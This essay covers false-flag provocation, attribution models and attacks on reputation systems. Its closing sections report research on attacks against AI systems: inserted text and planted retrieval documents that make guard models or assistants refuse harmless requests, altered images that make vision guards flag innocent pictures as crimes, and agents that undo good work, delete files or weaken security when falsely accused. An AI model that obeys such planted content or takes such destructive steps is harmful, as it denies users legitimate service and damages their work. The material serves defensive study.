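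James Johnson describes several hypothetical cases in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In one, a group hacks two rival states at once and makes each blame the other. In another, the group floods the internet with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers moving. In a third, a state leaks a deepfake of a rival's generals planning a surprise attack, and the intended victim's AI-assisted intelligence system detects it.

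Johnson also gives a real example from 2016, when the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. This forgery fooled a minister, but to start a war, a forgery must also survive checks by people with better sources, and the accused state must fail to disprove it in time.

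Since Johnson's article, AI has made convincing video much easier to produce, which simplifies the first step in these scenarios. But officials who know this have less reason to trust a video. Johnson's argument is strongest for governments that might launch missiles on warning of an attack, because they would have only minutes to check.

### How staged signals make real ones useless

Suppose a defender thinks its neighbour is hostile in 10 per cent of periods, and responds when it puts the chance of hostility above 50 per cent. A signal, such as an intrusion from the neighbour's servers, appears in 90 per cent of hostile periods and 5 per cent of peaceful ones. A provocateur starts staging the same signal in 20 per cent of peaceful periods. The table shows the counts over 1,000 periods.

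| | Without a provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in the 100 hostile periods | 90 | 90 |
| Signals in the 900 peaceful periods | 45 | 216 |
| Chance that a signal means hostility | 67% | 29% |

The provocateur stages 180 signals, but nine fall in periods that would have had a signal anyway, so the number of peaceful periods with a signal rises by 171.

At 29 per cent, a defender who knows about the provocateur stops responding to the signal, whether it is staged or real. If a hostile neighbour exploits this by attacking more often, hostile periods could rise from 10 to about 21 per cent of all periods before the signal again justified a response.

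A careful provocateur would therefore limit how often it fakes the signal. In this example, if it does so in fewer than about 5 per cent of peaceful periods, the signal stays above the defender's threshold and every fake brings a response. Several provocateurs acting separately would find this restraint difficult, because each gains from its own fakes but all of them lose when the defender stops believing the signal.

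### A model of imperfect attribution

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers, at most one of whom can attack in each period. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, then decides whom to punish.

Punishment costs an attacker 1, and each attacker privately knows what it would gain from an attack. The defender gains *y* by punishing a guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. It should therefore punish a suspect when

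chance of guilt > 1 − *y*.

If *y* is 1/4, for example, the defender's threshold is 75 per cent.

The defender can make three kinds of error. Baliga and colleagues use "false alarm" for cases in which nobody attacked. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate such an attack. A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. Iran blamed faulty parts and poor engineering for broken centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant, when the cause was a computer worm called Stuxnet. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

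When victims can misidentify their attackers, one attacker's decisions affect another's. Suppose that attacks by countries A and B leave the same traces, and that each country has the same number of opportunities to attack. If A takes 40 per cent of its opportunities and B takes 10 per cent, an attack is 80 per cent likely to be A's. If A becomes more aggressive and takes 90 per cent, an attack is 90 per cent likely to be A's. The suspicion falling on B drops from 20 to 10 per cent, so B has less to fear and attacks more too.

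Suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other, so this does not lead to unlimited escalation. If A and B both doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before. But the link means that a defender can't deal with its enemies one at a time. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Alexander Wolitzky said that habitually retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

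In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate the others, that attacker prefers to imitate countries that are aggressive, easy to detect and identify, or easy to mimic. This fits the choice of North Korea and Iran as cover. A bad reputation can also protect a country. In the early 2000s, hackers stole military data from American networks in a campaign called Titan Rain, and experts suspected the Chinese government. But anyone wanting to avoid blame would have had good reason to work through Chinese computers, and the United States did not retaliate.

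### When better attribution makes things worse

In the model, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it catches attacks it used to miss and identifies the attackers correctly. The defender can even benefit from failing to detect an attack that it could not confidently blame on anyone, because detecting such attacks makes the evidence about other potential attackers less clear.

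Detecting more attacks without identifying the attackers can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, Iran watches for attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Then it learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look Saudi.

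An attack that looks Saudi is now only about 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls from 76 to 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating after those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, even though Iran is detecting more attacks than before.

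Seeking certainty about who is responsible can also lead to more attacks. Suppose that when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, the United States is 50 per cent sure of North Korea's guilt, exactly its threshold. It then discovers code that only North Korean hackers use, which appears in a third of the real North Korean attacks it would previously have traced to those servers. An attack with the code is certain to be North Korean, but one without it now looks more like a false alarm. If North Korea attacked as often as before, the United States would be only 40 per cent sure of its guilt when the code was missing. In the new equilibrium, North Korea attacks in a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

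These results depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. Baliga and colleagues point out that an improvement the attackers don't know about can only help the defender. This is a good reason to keep forensic methods secret, even if the threshold is public. Securelist's article showed future forgers that they need to match a header to the rest of the program. But secrecy would have left the false evidence against North Korea unrefuted, and other governments might have acted on it.

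### Promising to retaliate

A defender that waits until after each attack to decide whether to retaliate will retaliate too little, because by then it is too late to deter that attack. It does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, but that policy need not call for retaliation after every signal.

In one of the paper's examples, the defender may see a moderate signal or a strong one. Without a commitment, it retaliates half the time after either. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the moderate one. This is just enough to deter the half of attackers with the least to gain. With fewer attacks, a moderate signal is only 25 per cent likely to come from a real attack, compared with 50 per cent before, so the defender is right to ignore it.

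The defender should also direct its threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. In the model, a more destructive weapon always helps the defender, but a milder one can hurt, because the defender will be tempted to use it whenever the evidence is doubtful. This is a drawback of graded responses, which otherwise help against small encroachments.

In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate, but can also gain by luring the attacker into attacking more.

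Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers don't care whether anyone else suffers retaliation. That describes Turla well, but a provocateur attacks to bring retaliation on someone else. A defender's promise to retaliate after the strongest signals is very useful to a provocateur who can forge them. The header in Olympic Destroyer looked like strong evidence because it was an exact match. The defender should therefore rank signals by how hard they are to fake, as well as by how closely they fit a suspect.

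In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Sandeep Baliga said that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. He advised governments to react forcefully when the proof is good enough, but to consider backing off when the evidence is noisy.

### Why a random threshold does not deter a provocateur

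The water-plant operator could deter large attacks by applying a strict threshold at random, because an attacker who guessed wrong lost everything. But a provocateur who guesses wrong loses only the effort of staging the signal, and if the guess is right, the response is directed at someone else.

Suppose the defender draws a strict threshold, one that even weak evidence will cross, 20 per cent of the time. A weak staged signal then works once in five tries on average. The chance that at least one of five tries works is

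1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

and with ten tries it is 0.89.

Suppose that a weak fake takes 1 unit of resources and a convincing one takes 10. If the threshold is always loose, the provocateur must use 10 units to get a response. If the threshold is strict 20 per cent of the time, the provocateur can keep trying weak fakes and will use 5 units on average, so randomising halves the resources needed to provoke a war. Weak fakes take fewer resources on average whenever the threshold is strict more than 10 per cent of the time. In one version of the water-plant game, the operator had to be strict 80 per cent of the time to deter the large attack. A provocateur using weak fakes would then need 1.25 units on average to get a response.

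A defender who has always been strict would make provocation harder by switching to these random draws, since the average effort needed to provoke a response would rise from 1 to 5. For the same reason, India could discourage provocation by answering only a random half of attacks. The benefit comes from responding less often, and a consistently loose threshold would protect the innocent party even better.

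Drawing the threshold at random helps the defender more if the defender can expose fakes. Suppose each fake has a 50 per cent chance of being exposed before the defender responds, and exposure ends the provocateur's campaign. If the threshold is always strict, the provocateur succeeds half the time. If it is strict only 20 per cent of the time, a provocateur that escapes exposure usually has to try again and risk exposure again, so its overall chance of success falls to about 17 per cent.

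### Verification, delay, contact and penalties

The best remedy is a second source of evidence that the provocateur does not control. In the example with 1,000 periods, staged signals had reduced the chance of hostility after a signal to 29 per cent. Suppose the defender can run a check that confirms 90 per cent of the genuine signals and only 10 per cent of the others. The chance of hostility is then 79 per cent after a signal that passes the check and about 4 per cent after one that fails. The defender can again respond to most real attacks while ignoring most of the fakes.

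This works only if the two sources are independent. A second ship-tracking site that buys data from the same supplier as the first adds nothing, whereas the Odessa webcam and the satellite images did not rely on AIS. Potential victims of a false flag can also supply evidence in advance. HMS Defender broadcast its true position as it passed Crimea, and Bergman notes that a false track could otherwise have shown it closer to the shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

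Checks take time. Kaspersky noticed the suspicious header within four days, but more than two and a half years passed before prosecutors charged anyone. Whether a defender should wait depends on how much worse a late response is than a prompt one. In the example, if a false alarm and a missed attack are equally harmful, waiting for the check is better than ignoring the signal as long as a late response leaves the defender with less than about 73 per cent of the harm of not responding. Waiting is easy for a government that has lost documents to spies, since it can retaliate just as well next month, but not possible for one that believes missiles are on their way.

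During the delay, the defender can contact the accused. The defender learns little from a denial, because guilty governments also deny responsibility. The accused has to offer something that a guilty party could not, such as access to its servers or proof that its ships were in port. Johnson suggests that a state whose missile launchers appear in false images could reassure its rival through a private channel. That is more likely to succeed if the two governments set up the channel before the crisis and the accused can let its rival check its claims.

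Contact with the accused can also reveal that they are a victim. The Iranian hackers almost certainly did not know that Turla was inside their systems, and they were in a good position to find traces of it. But Britain and the United States could not have warned them quietly without helping a group they regarded as hostile and revealing something about how they had discovered the intrusion.

Penalties for staging provocations can make the provocateur bear some of the risk. Suppose a provocateur values a war at 20, loses 1 by staging a weak fake, and succeeds one time in five. It then gains 3 per attempt on average. If investigators have a 10 per cent chance of tracing the fake to the provocateur, the penalty must be above 30 to deter it. At 50 per cent, a penalty above 6 is enough. Better investigation therefore allows a smaller penalty to deter, and makes that penalty less likely to fall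 on another innocent party.

American law already punishes some of this deception. The GRU indictment alleges that the hackers registered internet domains under false details, which would raise the maximum sentence for wire fraud from 20 to 27 years. But all six defendants were living in Russia when prosecutors charged them, so a longer sentence is not much of a threat unless their own government hands them over.

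## Software agents that rate one another and AI filters that can be set off

In some computer networks, software decides which devices to punish. In an ad hoc network, for example, wireless devices pass on one another's messages without a central base station. Forwarding messages drains a device's battery, so it does best if the others forward its messages and it drops theirs. To prevent this, the devices rate one another and stop cooperating with any neighbour whose score falls below a threshold. An encroacher can drop messages rarely enough to stay above the threshold, and a provocateur can use false complaints to push an innocent device's score down.

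AI companies also use software to screen requests to their models. An attacker can set off these filters so that they refuse harmless requests from other people.

### A score made of good and bad acts

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online traders that also suits devices in a network:

score = (good acts + 1) / (good acts + bad acts + 2).

The score estimates the chance that an agent's next act will be good. A newcomer starts at a neutral 0.5, and an agent with seven good acts and one bad one scores 0.8. If agents drop any partner whose score is below 0.7, a newcomer needs two good acts to qualify, so some agent must deal with it before it does.

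The score is a running total, but unlike the one in the water plant, it lets an attacker save up credit by behaving well.

### Spending a good reputation

After 20 good acts, an agent scores 21/22, or about 0.95. It can then cheat eight times and still score 21/30, or exactly 0.70. Its partners drop it only at the ninth. After 200 good acts, it could cheat 85 times. The agent with 20 good acts could also stop after cheating eight times and carry on indefinitely with three bad acts for every seven good ones. Sun, Han and Liu call this an on-off attack in *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks* (2008).

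Jøsang and Ismail describe people doing the same on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but not because of the ratings.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest that a score can weight each transaction by its value. If a trader makes twenty honest sales of $10 and then one fraudulent sale of $200, counting every sale equally gives a score of 0.91. If each $10 counts as one act, the fraud counts as twenty bad acts and the score falls to 0.50. To keep a good score after the fraud, the trader would need honest sales worth more than the fraud.

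### False complaints

Agents usually learn about most others second-hand, so the score has to include other agents' reports. In a bad-mouthing attack, some of those reports are false complaints. An honest agent with ten good acts scores 0.92. Three false complaints lower its score to 0.73, and a fourth lowers it to 0.69, so its partners drop it. Newcomers are the easiest targets, because an agent with only two good acts falls to 0.60 after one complaint.

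The formula counts a false complaint the same as a real offence, so an agent with 20 good acts can survive eight of either. Any change that makes the score less forgiving of cheats therefore also makes it easier to frame an honest agent. For example, raising the cutoff to 0.8 halves the number of times the agent with 20 good acts can cheat, from eight to four, but it also halves the number of false complaints needed to push the agent with ten good acts below the cutoff, from four to two.

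Agents could instead draw a fresh cutoff between 0.6 and 0.8 for each decision. The agent with 20 good acts could then cheat only four times without risking any business, and after cheating eight times it would lose half. But the honest agent with ten good acts would lose 7 per cent of its business after the second false complaint and 56 per cent after the fourth. With a fixed cutoff of 0.7, it would lose none after the first three. A random cutoff is also a weak deterrent here, because a cheating agent whose score falls below one cutoff loses only that transaction and can try the next partner.

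Trust scores are still better than no scores. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, simulated ad hoc networks under several attacks and found that their trust system, with built-in defences, let the network carry significantly more traffic and detected misbehaving devices effectively. A companion paper, *Attacks on trust evaluation in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006), also tested attacks and defences by simulation. Simulated attackers do what the researchers program them to do, so a real attacker who studied the defences might do better.

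### Forgetting good conduct faster than bad

The score assumes that each agent has a fixed chance of behaving well, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out, but an on-off attacker changes its behaviour on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail therefore give old acts less weight by multiplying the totals by a factor below 1 before adding each new act. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless record of good conduct counts as only ten good acts, and an agent can cheat only twice in a row before its partners drop it.

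That limits a spree but does much less against steady cheating, because the agents forget bad acts too. They can reduce this problem by forgetting good conduct faster than bad. The table compares three kinds of memory, using the same 0.7 cutoff.

| Share of the old total kept at each new act | Steady cheating that stays above the cutoff | False complaints needed to bring down an agent with 200 good acts | Average score of an honest agent that fails 5% of the time by accident |
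|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 acts in 10 | 86 | 0.95 |
| 90% of good and bad | 1 act in 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 90% of good, 99% of bad | 1 act in 37 | 3 | 0.64 |

A long memory for bad acts nearly ends steady cheating. However, it also excludes an honest device with a slightly unreliable radio, and it lets a slanderer push a reliable agent below the cutoff with one false complaint in every 36 reports.

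A dropped agent may also find it hard to return, because it has no partners left to show good conduct to. If the others simply let its record fade, its score drifts towards 0.5, which is still too low to regain partners. Designers therefore add redemption schemes that let an agent earn its way back, but an on-off attacker can exploit these as well. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, designed a scheme meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice, and tested it in a simulated network of wireless sensors. Such a scheme needs evidence about why an act failed, which a count of good and bad acts does not contain.

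### Weighing complaints by who makes them

Jøsang and Ismail also propose giving less weight to reports from agents with poor reputations. Under their rule, if a reporter has *g* good acts and no bad ones, its *n* complaints about someone count as

*g* × *n* / (*g* + *n* + 2).

Four complaints from a reporter with ten good acts count as 2.5. The honest agent, which also has ten good acts, then scores 0.76 and keeps its partners. The reporter would need to make eight complaints for the agent to lose them. Complaints from brand-new accounts are ignored, so an attacker can't succeed just by creating many accounts to make false complaints.

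This defence has three drawbacks. A cheat can prey on newcomers, because other agents ignore their complaints. A patient attacker can build up trust first, and after 100 good acts, four lies are again enough. An agent may also be a reliable partner but a dishonest witness, such as a device that forwards every message it receives but lies about its neighbours.

An attacker can also turn honest witnesses against each other by treating half the network well and cheating the other half. Each half truthfully reports what it has seen and concludes that the other is lying. If the agents judge witnesses by whether their reports agree, they will start to discount honest witnesses.

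### Checking complaints directly

Agents can investigate complaints themselves, for example by sending the accused device a test message and listening to hear whether the device forwards it. Checking every complaint takes time and battery power, and an attacker can use up more of both by filing many complaints. The agents could instead check a random sample and expel anyone they catch lying. A slanderer's chance of getting four lies through unchecked is about 6 per cent if the agents check half of all complaints, and about 41 per cent if they check one in five.

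Random checks deter a slanderer better than a random cutoff does, because the slanderer is the one punished if caught. But expulsion is a weak penalty if the slanderer can return under a new name, a trick Jøsang and Ismail warn about. A check may also be inconclusive, because an accused device that passes might have dropped the earlier message by accident, or might have detected the test and behaved well. Expelling the complainant on that evidence would discourage honest complaints.

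### Setting off an AI filter

A guard model is an AI model that labels a request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Like any classifier, it has a decision threshold. Most research on attacks against these filters is about getting harmful requests past them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies the reverse, in which an attacker makes a filter block harmless requests.

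In the main design, the attacker inserts a short text into the template that a user's software adds to every request. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, block over 97 per cent of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 was easier to set off than the original Llama Guard. Text inserted at a random position worked 84 per cent of the time on Llama Guard 3 and 54 per cent on the original.

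Those attackers could inspect the guard model's parameters, which Meta publishes. Attackers who could only send requests and see the answers succeeded about 18 percentage points less often on Llama Guard 3, and less than 16 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hiding the parameters therefore gave Llama Guard 3 only modest protection. Secrecy alone cannot explain the low success rate on GPT-4o, because GPT-4o is also a larger and more capable model.

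Zhang and colleagues tried defences that other researchers had designed against attempts to get past filters. One defence randomly altered part of each request before screening it, which resembles a random threshold. It made the attack less successful, but even when nobody was attacking, the filter caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful, it would miss at least seven and wrongly block about a hundred.

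### Planted documents

The 2024 attack required tampering with the victim's own software. Researchers have since shown that this is unnecessary if the AI system searches for documents to help it answer. Many systems search a collection, such as a set of web pages, and give the model the most relevant documents along with the user's question. An attacker who can add a page to the collection can reach everyone who asks about that page's subject.

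Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted texts in the collections that a model draws on to answer questions. Each text contained a request the model would refuse, so that it would also refuse the user's harmless question. They used three standard sets of questions, leaving out any that the system could not answer before the attack. GPT-4 refused 79 per cent of the questions in one set and about 25 per cent in the other two. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, but the attack needed at most one planted text per question. When the attackers knew how the search worked, one text could block several questions.

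Newer models largely ignore these texts because their developers have trained them to be wary of commands inside documents. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, therefore planted documents that contain no commands but present the subject of a question as risky or restricted, so that the model refuses out of its own caution. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, refused or failed to answer harmless questions.

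| Question set | 2025 design | 2026 design | 2026 design, with a second check of each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.6% | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| MS MARCO | 2.0% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| HotpotQA | 4.6% | 94.5% | 93.8% |

The 2026 design planted one document per question, and the search did not always find it. On MS MARCO, for instance, the search found it only 71 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.2 refused nearly every time the document turned up.

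Li and colleagues prepared the documents by testing them on other models, without access to the system they were attacking. Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, made GPT-5.2 refuse to answer 83 per cent of the Natural Questions set. Li and colleagues attribute this to different companies having similar safety rules. Keeping a filter secret gives a company little protection if an attacker can test documents on a competitor's model with similar rules.

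The second check did little good because the planted document gave it the same plausible reason to refuse. A fake-news filter reduced refusals to 54 per cent on Natural Questions but hardly changed them on MS MARCO. Rewording the question reduced refusals to 44 per cent on MS MARCO but did not help on the other two datasets.

A system could set aside a suspicious document instead of refusing the question. If a search returns five documents, the system could try the question five more times, leaving out a different document each time. If it answers only when one document is missing, that document probably caused the refusal. This takes up to six times as much computing, and two planted documents would defeat this test. The system might also discard a genuine warning, so it would have to judge the risks of the question separately.

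### Harmless pictures that look criminal to a filter

Guard models also screen pictures. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless photographs that they say people would not notice. In their scenario, an attacker posts the altered pictures online, and other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, such as asking an AI service to edit a photo. Four guard models rejected between 76 and 86 per cent of these requests, but accepted nearly all of the same requests with the original pictures.

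The attacker could also choose which crime the filter flagged. When the attacker wanted a harmless picture labelled as violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave it that label about 80 per cent of the time, and it did the same for sex-related crime. If the service only rejects the picture, the user loses a little time, but if it suspends accounts or reports users to the police because of such labels, the attacker can frame people who have only downloaded a photograph. A person should check the picture before the service suspends or reports anyone, and in this case would see at once that it was harmless.

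Secrecy helps much more against this attack than against planted documents. Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the guard model, and pictures made for one model set off another less than 4 per cent of the time. A service with its own private guard model would so be fairly safe from pictures made for a public one. The low rate can also help an attacker who runs a competing service, since the pictures would disrupt the target but rarely set off the attacker's own filter.

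Standard image processing gave only partial protection. With a smaller change to the pictures, the attack worked 78 per cent of the time on Llama Guard 3 Vision. Compressing the pictures reduced this to 71 per cent, and smoothing them to 61 per cent. Shi and colleagues also warn that users may switch off a filter that keeps rejecting harmless requests. An attacker who caused these false alarms would then have removed the protection against real harm.

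### Agents that give in to a false accusation

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software and can act without asking a person to approve each step. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines what happens when someone falsely tells an agent that its correct work is wrong. The agent may accept the accusation and try to fix the work by undoing it, deleting files or weakening security settings.

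The accusation may come in a message, a planted file or the notes an agent keeps about a project. The tests vary how forceful the accusation is, from a mild challenge to direct blame, and whether the accuser claims authority, urgency or evidence. Some tests involve no attacker, because an agent can also be misled by a confusing environment or by its own mistaken account of what it did earlier.

An attacker who makes a false accusation directly to an agent only has to convince that agent, which then does the damage itself, whereas a bad-mouthing attack has to convince the agent's partners. This could make a reputation system do more harm than good. If the agent has deleted good work in response to the lie, anyone who checks the complaint afterwards will find real damage and lower the agent's rating. To judge the complaint fairly, the checker needs a copy of the work from before the accusation.
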